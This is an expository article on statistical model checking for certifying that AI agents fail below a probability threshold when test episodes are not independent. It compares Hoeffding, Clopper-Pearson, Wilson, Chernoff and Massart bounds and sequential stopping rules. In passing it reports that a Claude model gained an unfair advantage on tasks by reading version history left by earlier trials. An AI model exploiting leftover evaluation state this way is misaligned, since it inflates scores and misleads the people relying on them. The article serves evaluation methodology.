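# Statistical certification of safety probabilities for AI agents when test episodes are not independent

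## Probabilistic safety claims, test episodes and what independence means

Statistical model checking is a method for assessing the probability that a system satisfies a formal property. A tester runs the system many times, counts the runs in which the property holds, and uses the count to produce an estimate or a yes-or-no verdict, with a stated bound on the chance of error. Legay, Lukina and colleagues date the field to 2002 in *Statistical model checking* (2019). The older, numerical approach computes the probability from a complete mathematical model of the system. Legay and Delahaye point out in *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) that numerical algorithms work only for systems with a particular structure and need a lot of time and memory, whereas the statistical method needs only an executable system.

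Statistical model checking is a natural candidate for AI agents because nobody has a usable mathematical model of an agent, but anyone with access can run one. An AI agent is a learned model, today usually a large language model, together with software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. Applications are still few. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing agent safety, recommends stating safety properties as probabilities but counts only one study in its corpus that does so. Runs are also slow. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026), statistical model checking of a simulated population took about 2 seconds for 20 runs, and 8,917 seconds for the same 20 runs with one language-model agent in the population.

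The method's standard formulas assume that runs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that no run's outcome affects another's and all runs have the same probability of failure. An agent that remembers earlier runs, learns from them or shares files with them can violate both conditions. Evaluators then have to establish what they can still infer from the number of failures.

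### A safety property that a finite run can settle

An agent with access to a file system might be required to avoid deleting any protected file within 200 steps in at least 99% of episodes. An episode is one complete run of the agent, which here ends at step 200 or when the agent finishes its task, whichever comes first. Developers test for this kind of accident. For example, OpenAI evaluated whether its model GPT-5.5 preserves users' changes and avoids accidental destructive actions.

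The 99% makes the requirement probabilistic. A deterministic requirement would allow no deletion in any possible episode. In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue that proving a deterministic requirement is impractical for AI systems in complicated surroundings, and that developers should instead prove that the failure rate is below a threshold. The thresholds they cite include one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft and one in ten thousand items for robots that handle objects. A limit of 1% is lax by comparison, but it keeps the arithmetic easy to follow.

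For episode i, X_i = 1 if the agent deletes the file and X_i = 0 if it does not. (He and colleagues also use 1 for the unsafe case, while Legay and Delahaye use 1 for a run that satisfies the property.) If p is the probability of failure, "safe in at least 99% of episodes" means p ≤ 0.01.

The encoding works only if every episode can be scored 0 or 1 in finite time. Suppose the requirement were that the agent never deletes the file, however long it runs. A deletion at step 500 would show a violation, but even 10,000 safe steps would not show compliance, so the tester could never record a 0. The 200-step limit avoids this problem because every episode can be scored by step 200.

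The tester also needs a definite rule for deciding whether an episode counts as a failure. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript (the full record of a trial) from the outcome (the final state of the environment). An agent that deletes the file at step 40 and restores it from a backup at step 90 fails if the rule is applied to the transcript but passes if it is applied to the outcome. Either choice gives a valid 0/1 variable, but the two variables have different failure probabilities, so a bound on one may not hold for the other.

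Legay and Delahaye warn that the method cannot handle systems that mix chance with choices that have no assigned probability. This restriction matters more for agents than for circuits because users and attackers make such choices. The tester therefore has to fix their behaviour or draw it from a specified distribution, and p applies only to that behaviour or distribution.

### What "at most 1%, at 95% confidence" means

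The claim to certify is that the agent fails in at most 1% of episodes, at 95% confidence. The error margin, epsilon, is how far the estimated failure rate may lie from the true rate. The error probability, delta, is how often the procedure may give an estimate outside that margin, which is 0.05 at 95% confidence. An observed failure rate of 0.6% with a margin of 0.4 percentage points would support the claim.

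The 95% describes the procedure, not this particular agent. If the tester applied the procedure to many agents whose true failure probability exceeds 1%, it would wrongly certify at most 5% of them. The procedure may also fail to certify an agent that meets the requirement. For example, showing that an agent with a true failure probability of 0.99% meets it would take an enormous number of episodes, because 0.99% is so close to the 1% limit.

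A procedure is sound if its stated confidence holds for every possible true probability p. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, found that many existing tools do not meet this standard. Some of the methods they reject reach the stated confidence only on average over all values of p, and the shortfall can be large at the low failure probabilities that safety claims concern. For example, suppose an agent fails in 1% of episodes, and its failure rate is estimated with the interval taught in most introductory courses, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. The chance of seeing no failures in 50 independent episodes is 0.99 to the power 50, or about 60%. When that happens, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 0% and misses the true value. The nominal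 95% interval therefore contains the true value only about 40% of the time.

Soundness in this sense still assumes i.i.d. runs. Budde and colleagues give each run the same success probability p and model the number of successes as binomial, which follows from that assumption. Their guarantee covers every value of p but not every form of dependence between episodes, so a procedure that is sound for i.i.d. episodes can fall far short of 95% coverage when episodes are not i.i.d.

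### Dependence inside an episode and between episodes

The steps within an episode depend heavily on each other, but this does not make the outcomes of different episodes dependent. An agent that misreads a directory listing at step 12 may then delete the wrong file at step 90, but the tester records only one 0 or 1 for the whole episode. Dependence between steps changes the size of p, but if each episode starts afresh, the recorded outcomes still behave like independent tosses of a coin with that p. Legay and Delahaye therefore do not require the Markov property, under which the next state depends only on the present one, except where one probabilistic requirement contains another. Each episode counts as one observation, so 300 episodes of 200 steps give 300 observations, not 60,000.

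Episodes are dependent if, for example, something left over from episode 7 changes the chance of failure in episode 8. The outcomes then no longer behave like tosses of one coin, and a count of failures can be much less informative than the same count from independent episodes.

Outcomes are independent if the probability of any combination is the product of the separate probabilities; for two episodes, P(X_1 = a and X_2 = b) = P(X_1 = a) × P(X_2 = b) for all values a and b. They are identically distributed if P(X_i = 1) is the same for every i. They are exchangeable if reordering the episodes leaves the probability of every pattern unchanged, so "failure, safe, safe" is as likely as "safe, safe, failure". I.i.d. outcomes are exchangeable, and exchangeable outcomes are identically distributed. However, exchangeable outcomes need not be independent, and identically distributed outcomes need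 not be exchangeable.

- Independent only: the agent starts each episode in a clean environment, but odd-numbered episodes use easy tasks with a failure probability of 0.5% and even-numbered ones use hard tasks with 1.5%. No outcome affects another, yet the probabilities differ and the order matters.
- Identically distributed only: episodes 1 and 2 run on one copy of the environment, which is corrupt with probability 1% and then makes both fail, while episode 3 runs on its own copy with the same risk. Each episode fails with probability 1%. The pattern "failure, failure, safe" can occur, but "failure, safe, failure" cannot, so the outcomes are neither independent nor exchangeable.
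- Exchangeable but not independent: before testing starts, chance decides which version of a tool the agent gets for the whole series. With probability 10% the version is faulty and each episode fails with probability 10%; otherwise no episode fails. Every episode has a failure probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and order is irrelevant. But once one episode has failed, the version must be the faulty one, and the probability that the next fails is 10%.

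The tool version in the last example is a hidden common cause, an unobserved fact that affects many episodes at once. The episodes are independent given the version. Independence always depends on what is held fixed, and a tester who runs every episode on one version has unintentionally held the version fixed.

### How learned agents break the assumptions

Memory is the most direct way for one test episode to affect another. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately links agent episodes in groups of four to six that share entities and a changeable database. In some episodes the agent learns a fact that it is not yet allowed to act on, and it needs that fact to succeed in later ones. During early runs, some agents processed refunds too soon, and later episodes were scored as successes because the work was already done. The experimenters changed the scoring so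 that an episode counts as a success only if the agent completes the task during that episode. Of 9,940 episodes, 22 began with the task already complete, and these now count as failures. The change removes the undeserved credit, but the score of each of the 22 is still determined by what the agent did in an earlier episode.

Developers may also change the agent between episodes by updating its weights or rewriting its instructions and surrounding software. Its failure probability can then change from one episode to the next, and the change may depend on earlier failures. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) keeps a limited form of independence, in which the outcome does not depend on the other records once the task and the current agent are given. To compare the current agent with a proposed successor, the procedure freezes both and runs each afresh on every evaluation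 task. It does not reuse the failures that put those tasks in the evaluation set, because a sample chosen for its failures would make the current agent look worse than it is.

Even when an agent keeps no memory between test episodes, the episodes can be dependent because they share an environment. Anthropic lists leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources as causes of correlated failures, and reports that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the version history left by previous trials. Trials that fail because the same machine runs short of memory are not independent. A stable setup can also affect all the episodes run on it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-percentage-point gap in scores between the most and least generously resourced setups on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. If a tester uses only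 one setup, it shifts the success rate by an unknown amount, and running more episodes on that setup does not average the shift away.

Test episodes can also be dependent because they share a task. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) describe testing as two draws: a task from a population of tasks, then an attempt at that task. Repeated attempts can be independent given the task, and enough of them will estimate the failure probability on that task to any desired precision. But they all share one draw from the task population, so more attempts cannot remove the uncertainty about unseen tasks. Milletarì and Kundu model the tasks in a benchmark as independent draws, and they acknowledge that deliberately selected or related tasks may not satisfy this assumption. For example, ten file-handling tasks written from one template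 may well all contain the same trap.

The mix of tasks can change too. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, the agent fails on one task with probability 80% and on another with probability 20%. The overall failure probability is 65% when three quarters of requests are for the harder task, and falls to 50% when requests are split evenly, although the agent has not changed.

### Four things a certificate may be about

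"The agent fails in at most 1% of episodes" sounds like one claim. Without the i.i.d. assumption it can mean at least four things.

A safety certificate may concern the marginal failure probability, which is an episode's probability of failure before anyone has seen any outcome. It may instead concern the conditional failure probabilities p_i, where p_i is the probability that episode i fails given everything that happened before it. The certificate can bound the average of the p_i over the n tested episodes, (p_1 + … + p_n)/n, or it can bound each p_i after every possible history. Finally, it may concern the episodes that users will meet after deployment.

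Under i.i.d. sampling, the past doesn't change the next probability, so every p_i equals p, and all four quantities are equal as long as deployment continues the same sequence. The faulty tool version makes them differ. In the table, "everything that happened before" includes the choice of version, whether or not the tester knows it.

| What the certificate bounds | I.i.d. episodes with p = 1% | Tool version faulty with probability 10% |
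|---|---|---|
| Marginal failure probability | 1% | 1% |
| Average conditional probability over the tested episodes | 1% | 10% in a faulty series, 0% in any other |
| Largest conditional probability after any history | 1% | 10% |
| Failure probability in deployment | 1% | 0% or 10% if the tested version stays in use; 1% for one episode with a newly drawn version |

The marginal probability meets the 1% limit here, but no single test series would show this. Each series uses only one randomly drawn version, so a long series has either a failure rate near 10% or no failures.

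A cap on every conditional probability is the most demanding of the bounds on tested episodes. It implies the same bound on the average and on the marginal probability, since the marginal probability is the mean of p_i over all histories. The converse is false, which matters when harm requires several failures. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study how to certify that an agent is unlikely to complete a dangerous multi-stage task. In their example, every attempt in a series succeeds if a hidden variable equals one, which happens with probability r, and every attempt fails otherwise. Each attempt therefore succeeds with probability r, but two stages in a row also succeed with probability r, where independence would give r squared. If r is 1%, both stages succeed in one series in a hundred, rather than the one in ten thousand expected under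 independence. They therefore require their cap to hold after every complete history, including the agent's memory and the state of its software.

The average over tested episodes is a weaker target, and it describes only the agent's past behavior. If an agent's failure probability is 0.2% in the first half of testing and 1.8% in the second, the average is 1%, but the agent is deployed with a failure probability of 1.8%. Conditional probabilities are attractive because a bound on them need not assume independence. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which covers multi-agent systems, constructs a certificate that restricts only the mean outcome given the past, so missions need not be independent.

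Test outcomes support claims about deployment only under a further assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that the probabilities measured in testing also cap those in deployment, after every history, and call this the transport assumption. They note that the test itself does not check it. Test suites often differ from ordinary use by design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that error rates in its hardest safety conversations are unrepresentative of average production traffic, and that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. For the protected file, a bound obtained in clean test environments holds in deployment only if the agent's memory, tools and tasks there never raise its failure probability above the certified level.

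## How many episodes a fixed-size test needs

If episodes are i.i.d., a tester can calculate in advance how many to run, but the number depends heavily on the method. One standard bound requires 14,979 episodes without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent fails in at most 1% of episodes, while an exact calculation requires 299. Both methods are sound, and their proofs use independence at the same step.

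### The Okamoto bound, step by step

Many model-checking tools use a bound that Masashi Okamoto proved in 1959. It is also named after Wassily Hoeffding, who later published a more general inequality. The bound limits the probability that the observed failure rate, the number of failures divided by n, differs from the true probability p by epsilon or more. In a safety test, the dangerous error is an observed rate that is too low, so the derivation below covers that case.

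Let Y_i = p − X_i. The observed rate is at least epsilon below p when Y_1 + … + Y_n ≥ n × epsilon. We write exp(x) for e to the power x and E for the expected value.

1. Apply Markov's inequality to an exponential. For any t > 0, the sum reaches n × epsilon exactly when exp(t × sum) reaches exp(t × n × epsilon). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. The probability of the miss is therefore at most exp(−t × n × epsilon) × E[exp(tY_1) × … × exp(tY_n)].
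2. Factor the mean. If the episodes are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, E[exp(tY_1)] × … × E[exp(tY_n)].
3. Bound each factor. Y_i has mean zero and takes two values that lie 1 apart. The second derivative of the logarithm of E[exp(tY_i)] is the variance of a quantity with the same two possible values, and such a variance never exceeds 1/4. Integrating twice shows that each factor is at most exp(t²/8).
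4. Choose the best t. The bound is now exp(−t × n × epsilon + n × t²/8). It is smallest at t = 4 × epsilon, where it equals exp(−2 × n × epsilon²).

Only step 2 uses independence. Markov's inequality holds for any non-negative quantity, and step 3 involves only one episode at a time. A proof for dependent episodes therefore has to replace step 2, for example by using each episode's failure probability given the earlier episodes.

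The proof does not need the episodes to be identically distributed. If independent episodes have different failure probabilities p_i, the tester can set Y_i = p_i − X_i and repeat every step, because the bound in step 3 is the same for every p_i. Budde and colleagues note that Hoeffding's inequality also covers this case. The result then applies to the average of the p_i, which is 1% for the agent that alternates between easy and hard tasks.

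The same argument bounds the probability that the observed rate is too high. Adding the two cases gives 2 × exp(−2 × n × epsilon²), which is at most delta when

n ≥ ln(2/delta) / (2 × epsilon²).

For epsilon = 0.01 and delta = 0.05, the test needs 18,445 episodes (ln(40), about 3.689, divided by 0.0002). Doubling the precision by halving epsilon quadruples that number, while raising the confidence by lowering delta from 5% to 1% adds about 44%.

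A margin of one percentage point is too wide for a 1% limit, because the observed failure rate plus the margin stays within the limit only if no episode fails. To certify an agent whose observed failure rate is 0.6%, the tester needs a margin of 0.4 percentage points, for which the formula gives 115,278 episodes.

### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Okamoto's formula requires many episodes because it has to work for every p. Clopper and Pearson's 1934 interval instead uses the exact distribution of the number of failures. In n i.i.d. episodes, the probability of exactly k failures is the number of ways to place k failures among n episodes, times p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). This formula assumes independence because it multiplies the episodes' probabilities, and identical distribution because it uses the same p for every episode.

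Suppose the tester observes k failures. The probability of k or fewer failures falls as p rises, and the upper end of the interval is the value of p at which this probability equals delta/2. The lower end is the value of p at which the probability of k or more failures equals delta/2, or zero if there were no failures.

This construction guarantees coverage for every p. The interval lies entirely below the true p only if the tester observes a count so low that, under the true p, the probability of that count or a lower one is below delta/2. The total probability of all such counts is therefore also below delta/2. The same bound applies to counts that are too high, so the interval misses p with probability at most delta.

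According to *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (2014), the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval still covers the average failure probability when independent episodes have different failure probabilities, but the one-sided version can fail to cover it.

Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) prove in *What Are the Odds?* that the interval is widest when exactly half the episodes fail. To plan a test, the tester can therefore search for the smallest n at which even this interval is no wider than 2 × epsilon. For epsilon = 0.01 and delta = 0.05, Budde and colleagues obtain 9,701 episodes, a little over half of Okamoto's 18,445. The interval is much narrower for an agent that rarely fails. With 97 failures in 9,701 episodes, it runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%.

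Budde and colleagues advise against using the Okamoto bound to estimate probabilities, because it gives more confidence than the tester asked for and therefore needs more runs. Their evidence that Clopper-Pearson always needs fewer runs was experimental, but *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) has since proved that the Clopper-Pearson interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval. Of the eight tools that Budde and colleagues found to support a fixed number of runs, five use a sound method by default, and three of those five use Okamoto.

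The advice is right for i.i.d. episodes. When episodes are dependent, Okamoto's proof is easier to adapt because only its second step needs replacing. The Clopper-Pearson calculation requires the whole distribution of the number of failures, which a tester rarely knows when episodes affect each other.

### Why Wald and Wilson intervals are unsound

The textbook Wald interval shrinks to a single point when no episode fails. The Wilson score interval keeps a positive width in this case. It contains every candidate probability p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is calculated from p itself as the square root of p(1 − p)/n.

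Both intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the failure rate over many episodes approximately follows a symmetric, bell-shaped curve. The approximation is poor when failures are rare. If three failures are expected, the count can fall at most three below its mean but can rise much further above it.

The one-sided 95% Wilson limit uses 1.645 standard errors, and after n clean episodes it equals 2.706/(n + 2.706). This limit drops to 1% after 268 clean episodes, so a tester who relied on it would then certify that the agent fails in at most 1% of episodes. But an agent that fails in 1% of episodes has a 0.99^268, or 6.8%, chance of completing 268 without a failure. The tester would therefore wrongly certify agents with failure rates just above 1% almost 7% of the time, although the stated maximum is 5%.

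Statisticians have tried to fix the Wilson interval with a continuity correction, which widens it because the number of failures must be a whole number. Meggendorfer and colleagues list the corrected interval among the sound methods. Budde and colleagues, a group that includes all three of those authors, report that its coverage is too low at high confidence levels when p is close to 0 or 1, as it is in safety claims. Their tool, MODES, used the corrected interval by default in version 3.1.273 but had switched to Clopper-Pearson by version 3.1.281.

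Critics of the Clopper-Pearson interval usually call it too cautious. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper on evaluating language models with small samples, says the interval is often wider than its alternatives but confirms that its coverage is guaranteed for i.i.d. data. A narrower interval with approximate coverage may be good enough for a rough comparison of two models. But a tester who issues a safety certificate promises a maximum error rate, and so cannot give up guaranteed coverage to get a narrower interval.

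### A test that allows no failures

A tester who only wants to certify the 1% limit does not need a two-sided estimate. The cheapest fixed-size test is to run n episodes and certify the agent only if none fails. If the agent's failure probability is p, it passes with probability (1 − p)^n. An agent that violates the requirement has p above 0.01, so its chance of passing is below 0.99^n. The tester needs

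(1 − 0.01)^n ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.07, so 299 clean episodes are enough.

This is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit for zero failures. A two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% error probability at its upper end, so that end falls to 1% only after 368 episodes without a failure. A tester who uses a tool's two-sided interval therefore runs 69 more episodes than the claim requires.

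The formula (1 − p)^n multiplies the episodes' probabilities of being safe, which requires the episodes to be independent but not identically distributed. If independent episodes have different failure probabilities p_i, the product of the factors (1 − p_i) is at most (1 − average p_i)^n, so 299 episodes without a failure support the same claim about the average failure probability.

Because ln(0.05) is close to −3, the formula gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure probability after n clean episodes, at 95% confidence. UPPAAL's *Confidence Intervals*, a documentation page for a widely used model checker, applies this "rule of three" to a margin of 5 percentage points. The Hoeffding formula requires 738 runs regardless of the true probability, but 30 successes in a row are enough to put the success probability between 0.9 and 1.

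The 299-episode test often rejects agents that meet the requirement. An agent with a true failure probability of 0.5% passes only 22% of the time. A test that allows some failures needs more episodes but gives such agents a better chance of passing. The table uses the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit, and in every row an agent whose failure probability exceeds 1% has at most a 5% chance of being certified.

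| Failures allowed | Episodes needed | Chance of passing if p = 0.1% | Chance of passing if p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 10 | 1,693 | over 99.9% | 77% |

The tester has to choose the row before the first episode, because starting with the first row and moving to the second after a failure would give a bad agent two chances to pass. In the last row, ten failures in 1,693 episodes is an observed rate of about 0.6%. Okamoto's formula required 115,278 episodes for that rate, about 68 times as many.

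### Why the Okamoto bound needs fifty times as many episodes

For a fair comparison with the clean-run test, the Okamoto bound should also be one-sided. This means replacing ln(2/delta) with ln(1/delta), which gives 14,979 episodes for epsilon = 0.01 and delta = 0.05. If none fails, the observed failure rate plus the margin is 1%. The bound requires about 50 times as many clean episodes as the exact calculation to support the same claim.

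The whole difference comes from step 3 of the derivation. When epsilon equals p, steps 1 and 2 give (1 − p + p × exp(−t))^n. As t grows, this approaches (1 − p)^n, the formula behind the 299 episodes. Step 3 gives a looser bound because it replaces each factor with exp(t²/8), which must be large enough for every p.

Step 3 allows for a variance of 1/4 per episode, the variance of a fair coin. An episode that fails with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 at p = 1%, about 25 times smaller. Over 14,979 episodes, the observed failure rate of an agent with p = 1% has a standard deviation of about 0.08 percentage points. A margin of one percentage point is therefore more than 12 standard deviations, far more than 95% confidence requires.

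The smaller variance explains a factor of about 25, and the remaining factor of two comes from the lopsided distribution of rare events. A count with a mean of three is less likely to fall to zero than the usual bound for a bell curve with the same variance allows.

Two classical inequalities, Bennett's and Bernstein's, use the variance directly, but the variance of a 0/1 outcome depends on p, which the tester is trying to estimate. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that if the tester inserts the safe value of 1/4 for the variance, Bennett's inequality is always worse than Hoeffding's. Bernstein's is weaker still. The tester therefore needs some information about p to benefit from a smaller variance.

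### Errors relative to a small probability

A margin of error of one percentage point is too wide to be of much use for an agent that fails once in a thousand episodes. *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events* (McGrath and Burke, 2024) therefore argues that testers should define the margin relative to the probability they are estimating. For a failure probability of 1%, a relative margin of 10% means an error of at most 0.1 percentage points.

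The multiplicative Chernoff bound covers this case. Its proof also starts with Markov's inequality and the factoring step, so it needs independence too. But step 3 changes. E[exp(tX_i)] equals 1 + p × (exp(t) − 1), which is at most exp(p × (exp(t) − 1)). This bound keeps p in the exponent, so a small p makes it tighter. For a relative margin epsilon of at most 1, the probability of missing the margin in either direction is at most 2 × exp(−n × epsilon² × p/3), so the tester needs

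n ≥ 3 × ln(2/delta) / (epsilon² × p).

At p = 0.01, with a 10% margin (0.1 percentage points) and 95% confidence, this formula gives about 110,700 episodes. The Okamoto formula would need more than 1.8 million. *Sequential Schemes for Frequentist Estimation of Properties in Statistical Model Checking* (Jegourel, Sun and Dong, 2017) gives a sharper version of the first formula, with 2 + epsilon in place of 3, which lowers the number to 77,467.

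The formula requires the tester to run enough episodes to expect about 1,107 failures, whatever p is. An agent that fails a tenth as often therefore needs ten times as many episodes, and no fixed number works for every p. Jegourel and colleagues deal with this by choosing a floor below which the exact probability no longer matters. If the estimate is below the floor, the tester reports only that p is below it.

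Relative precision helps forecast how many failures a large deployment will produce, but it isn't needed to show that the failure probability is below 1%. Estimating a true failure probability of 0.1% to within a 10% relative margin would take over a million episodes, but an agent with that failure probability has a 92% chance of passing the 473-episode test that allows one failure.

### The Massart bound and a test in two steps

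A tester who wants an estimate with a fixed absolute margin can also exploit the small variance of rare failures. Pascal Massart proved a bound that does this. In the two-sided form that Jegourel and colleagues give, and for p below one half, the observed rate misses p by more than epsilon with probability at most

2 × exp(−n × epsilon² / (2v)), where v = (p + epsilon/3) × (1 − p − epsilon/3).

The quantity v is the variance of an episode's outcome when its failure probability is slightly higher than p. If v were 1/4, the formula would be Okamoto's. At p = 5%, with epsilon = 0.01 and delta = 0.05, v is about 0.05, and the Massart bound requires 3,725 episodes instead of Okamoto's 18,445. Jegourel and colleagues state the bound for epsilon smaller than p. If p is smaller than epsilon, the observed rate cannot fall more than epsilon below p, because it cannot be negative.

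Like the multiplicative bound, Massart's formula contains the unknown p. Jegourel and colleagues therefore split the error probability delta, allotting alpha to a rough confidence interval for p and delta − alpha to the final estimate. They then evaluate the Massart bound at the least favourable value in the rough interval, the one closest to one half.

Suppose the tester wants a margin of 0.4 percentage points at 95% confidence and sets alpha to 1%. In a first batch of 1,000 episodes, six fail, so the one-sided 99% Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the failure probability is about 1.45%. With p = 1.45% and the remaining error probability of 4%, the Massart bound requires about 7,600 further episodes. The total is about 8,600, compared with 115,278 for the Okamoto bound.

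If the final estimate uses only the second batch, adding two bounds shows that the procedure fails with probability at most 5%. The first interval misses p with probability at most 1%, and the probability that the first interval contains p but the second estimate misses its margin is at most 4%. This argument assumes that episodes are independent within each batch and that the two batches are independent of each other. If the agent remembers the first batch, its failure probability in the second may differ from that in the first.

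Sequential sampling can require far fewer runs when the event is rare. *On the Sequential Massart Algorithm for Statistical Model Checking* (Jegourel, Sun and Dong, 2018) includes a benchmark in which a cluster of workstations drops below its minimum quality of service with a probability of about 0.05%. For a margin of 0.01 percentage points at 95% confidence, the Okamoto bound requires more than 184 million runs, while the sequential algorithm averaged 462,077. The advantage disappears when the probability is near one half. With a margin of one percentage point, the algorithm averaged 1,318 runs at p = 1% and 7,192 at p = 10%, but at p = 50% it needed the full 18,445 that the Okamoto bound requires.

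The best alpha depends on the agent. With delta at 5%, the 2018 experiments used the fewest runs with alpha between 0.01% and 0.1% when p was 2%, and between 1% and 1.5% when p was 25%. The authors recommend an alpha closer to zero than to delta, because the number of runs grows quickly as alpha approaches delta.

The paper also tests simpler approximations to the Clopper-Pearson interval in the first step. With the Wald interval and p = 1%, the final estimate was within its margin in only 92.5% of 200 trials, because the interval was sometimes too narrow and the test ended too early. The Agresti-Coull interval, which adds a few artificial successes and failures before applying the Wald formula, caused no visible loss of coverage and reduced the average number of runs from 1,318 to 1,047. The paper recommends it for practical use, but it has no coverage guarantee, so a tester who needs one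 should keep Clopper-Pearson.

In the 2017 and 2018 papers, the algorithm recalculates the interval and the required number of runs after every run. Budde and colleagues describe the scheme in the journal version (Jegourel, Sun and Dong, 2019) as a two-step approach and accept it as sound. Their acceptance does not cover the simpler method of recomputing a Clopper-Pearson interval after every run and stopping once it is narrow enough. The interval's width depends on the same outcomes as the estimate, so a tester who uses this method tends to stop at estimates that make the interval narrow.

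## Stopping rules that decide when to end testing

In a fixed-size test, the tester must run every planned episode, even if the agent has already failed too often to pass. A stopping rule ends the test based on the outcomes so far, which can save many slow episodes. But each look at the results is another chance to see a misleading one, so the rule has to account for repeated looks.

### Why repeated looks weaken a certificate

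Suppose a tester wants to show that an agent's failure probability is below 1% and hopes for 299 episodes without a failure, but one episode fails. At most one failure in 473 episodes would also support the claim, so the tester continues, and after a second failure aims for at most two in 628. If the agent's true failure probability is 1%, each test alone would certify it at most 5% of the time, but the three in sequence would certify it just over 9% of the time. The agent passes at 299 episodes with probability 5.0%. With probability 2.6%, it fails exactly once in the first 299 episodes and not at all in the next 174, and so passes at 473. The third test adds another 1.8%.

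Each further look at the results adds to the probability of error. Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2014) explain why in *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking*. The number of failures fluctuates around its expected value, and the typical fluctuation grows with the square root of the number of episodes. If the stopping boundary grows no faster than that, the count eventually crosses it. A confidence limit recomputed at a constant 95% sets such a boundary, so a tester who kept testing indefinitely would eventually certify every agent whose failure probability is exactly 1%.

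Estimation has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the tester recomputes a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval after every episode and stops once it extends no more than one percentage point from the estimate. This rule tends to stop at estimates that make the interval narrow. Jegourel and colleagues simulated it 200 times for each of seven values of the true probability p. The estimate was within one percentage point of p in 94% of trials at p = 2% and in 94.5% at p = 50%. With only 200 trials, those figures are too close to 95% to prove a shortfall. Budde and colleagues calculated the coverage directly for a margin of five percentage points at 90% confidence and found that it drops below 90% for some values of p.

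Jesse Frey's correction restores the guarantee by calculating in advance a stricter confidence level to use each time the results are checked. The calculation has to count the sequences of outcomes that lead to each possible stopping point. Jegourel and colleagues could not complete it for margins below ten percentage points because the counts exceeded 10^309.

The Massart-based algorithm of Jegourel and colleagues also recomputes its rough interval for p after every run, but its theorem accounts for the chance of error in only one interval. In the simulations, the estimate stayed within its margin in at least 99% of trials at every probability tested, so this gap in the proof may matter little in practice. The version that uses two separate batches avoids the gap.

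### The Chow-Robbins rule and the tools that use it

The standard rule for stopping at a chosen precision comes from Chow and Robbins (1965), who proposed recomputing the Wald interval after every run and stopping once its half-width is at most epsilon. They proved that the interval's coverage approaches the stated confidence as epsilon shrinks to zero. A smaller epsilon requires more runs, and the normal approximation behind the interval becomes accurate as runs accumulate. The theorem does not guarantee that coverage at any particular epsilon.

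The rule does especially badly when failures are rare. Suppose the tester wants a margin of 0.4 percentage points and starts checking after 100 episodes. An agent with a failure probability of 1% has a 37% chance of completing those 100 episodes without a failure. The estimated standard error is then zero, so testing stops at once and the reported failure probability is 0%. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true value at most 63% of the time. Starting the checks after 1,000 episodes solves the problem for this agent, but an agent that fails once in a thousand episodes has the same 37% chance of completing those 1,000 episodes without a failure.

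Many tools nevertheless use such rules by default. Budde and colleagues surveyed ten tools that choose the number of runs after the user sets a margin. Only two, Plasma Lab and SBIP, had a sound default for estimating probabilities, and both calculate Okamoto's number before the first run. COSMOS and MultiVeStA used Chow-Robbins. FIG, HYPEG and PRISM used the same procedure with Student's t-distribution in place of the normal distribution, and UPPAAL SMC used it with Clopper-Pearson intervals. SMC Storm and the older version of MODES used a rule by Jianhua Chen that kept its coverage in experiments. But nobody has proved Chen's rule sound for p near one half, and for other values of p the proof covers errors on only one side.

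The survey relies on the papers describing the tools and, for some tools, on versions available up to October 2024. Its authors have since changed MODES to calculate the number of runs in advance. Defaults in the other tools may have changed too, so a tester should check which method the installed version uses before relying on its confidence level.

*PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer Python package that applies these methods to neural agents in any environment with the Gymnasium interface, the common standard in reinforcement learning. The package needs no formal model of the environment. It runs evaluation episodes separately from training, so the agent does not explore or learn during testing. This separation matters for both the i.i.d. assumption and accuracy. In the paper's experiments, the average score recorded during training mostly lay outside the confidence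 interval from separate evaluation.

PyDSMC offers sound methods, but the user must select them. By default, it aims for a relative margin of 5% at 95% confidence and stops by the Chow-Robbins rule or its Student's t version. Gros and colleagues include the default methods because they are standard practice and need fewer runs, but recommend the sound ones for safety-critical uses. In their experiments, Clopper-Pearson needed about twice as many runs as the normal interval.

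One of their results shows how the default can affect a safety claim. For an agent that has to avoid moving obstacles on a grid, they report a collision probability of 0.0 with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0, and list the estimate as converged after 1,000 episodes. If none of those episodes contained a collision, the exact 95% upper limit at that point was about 0.3%, which is low enough to meet a 1% limit but well above the reported upper limit of 0.0.

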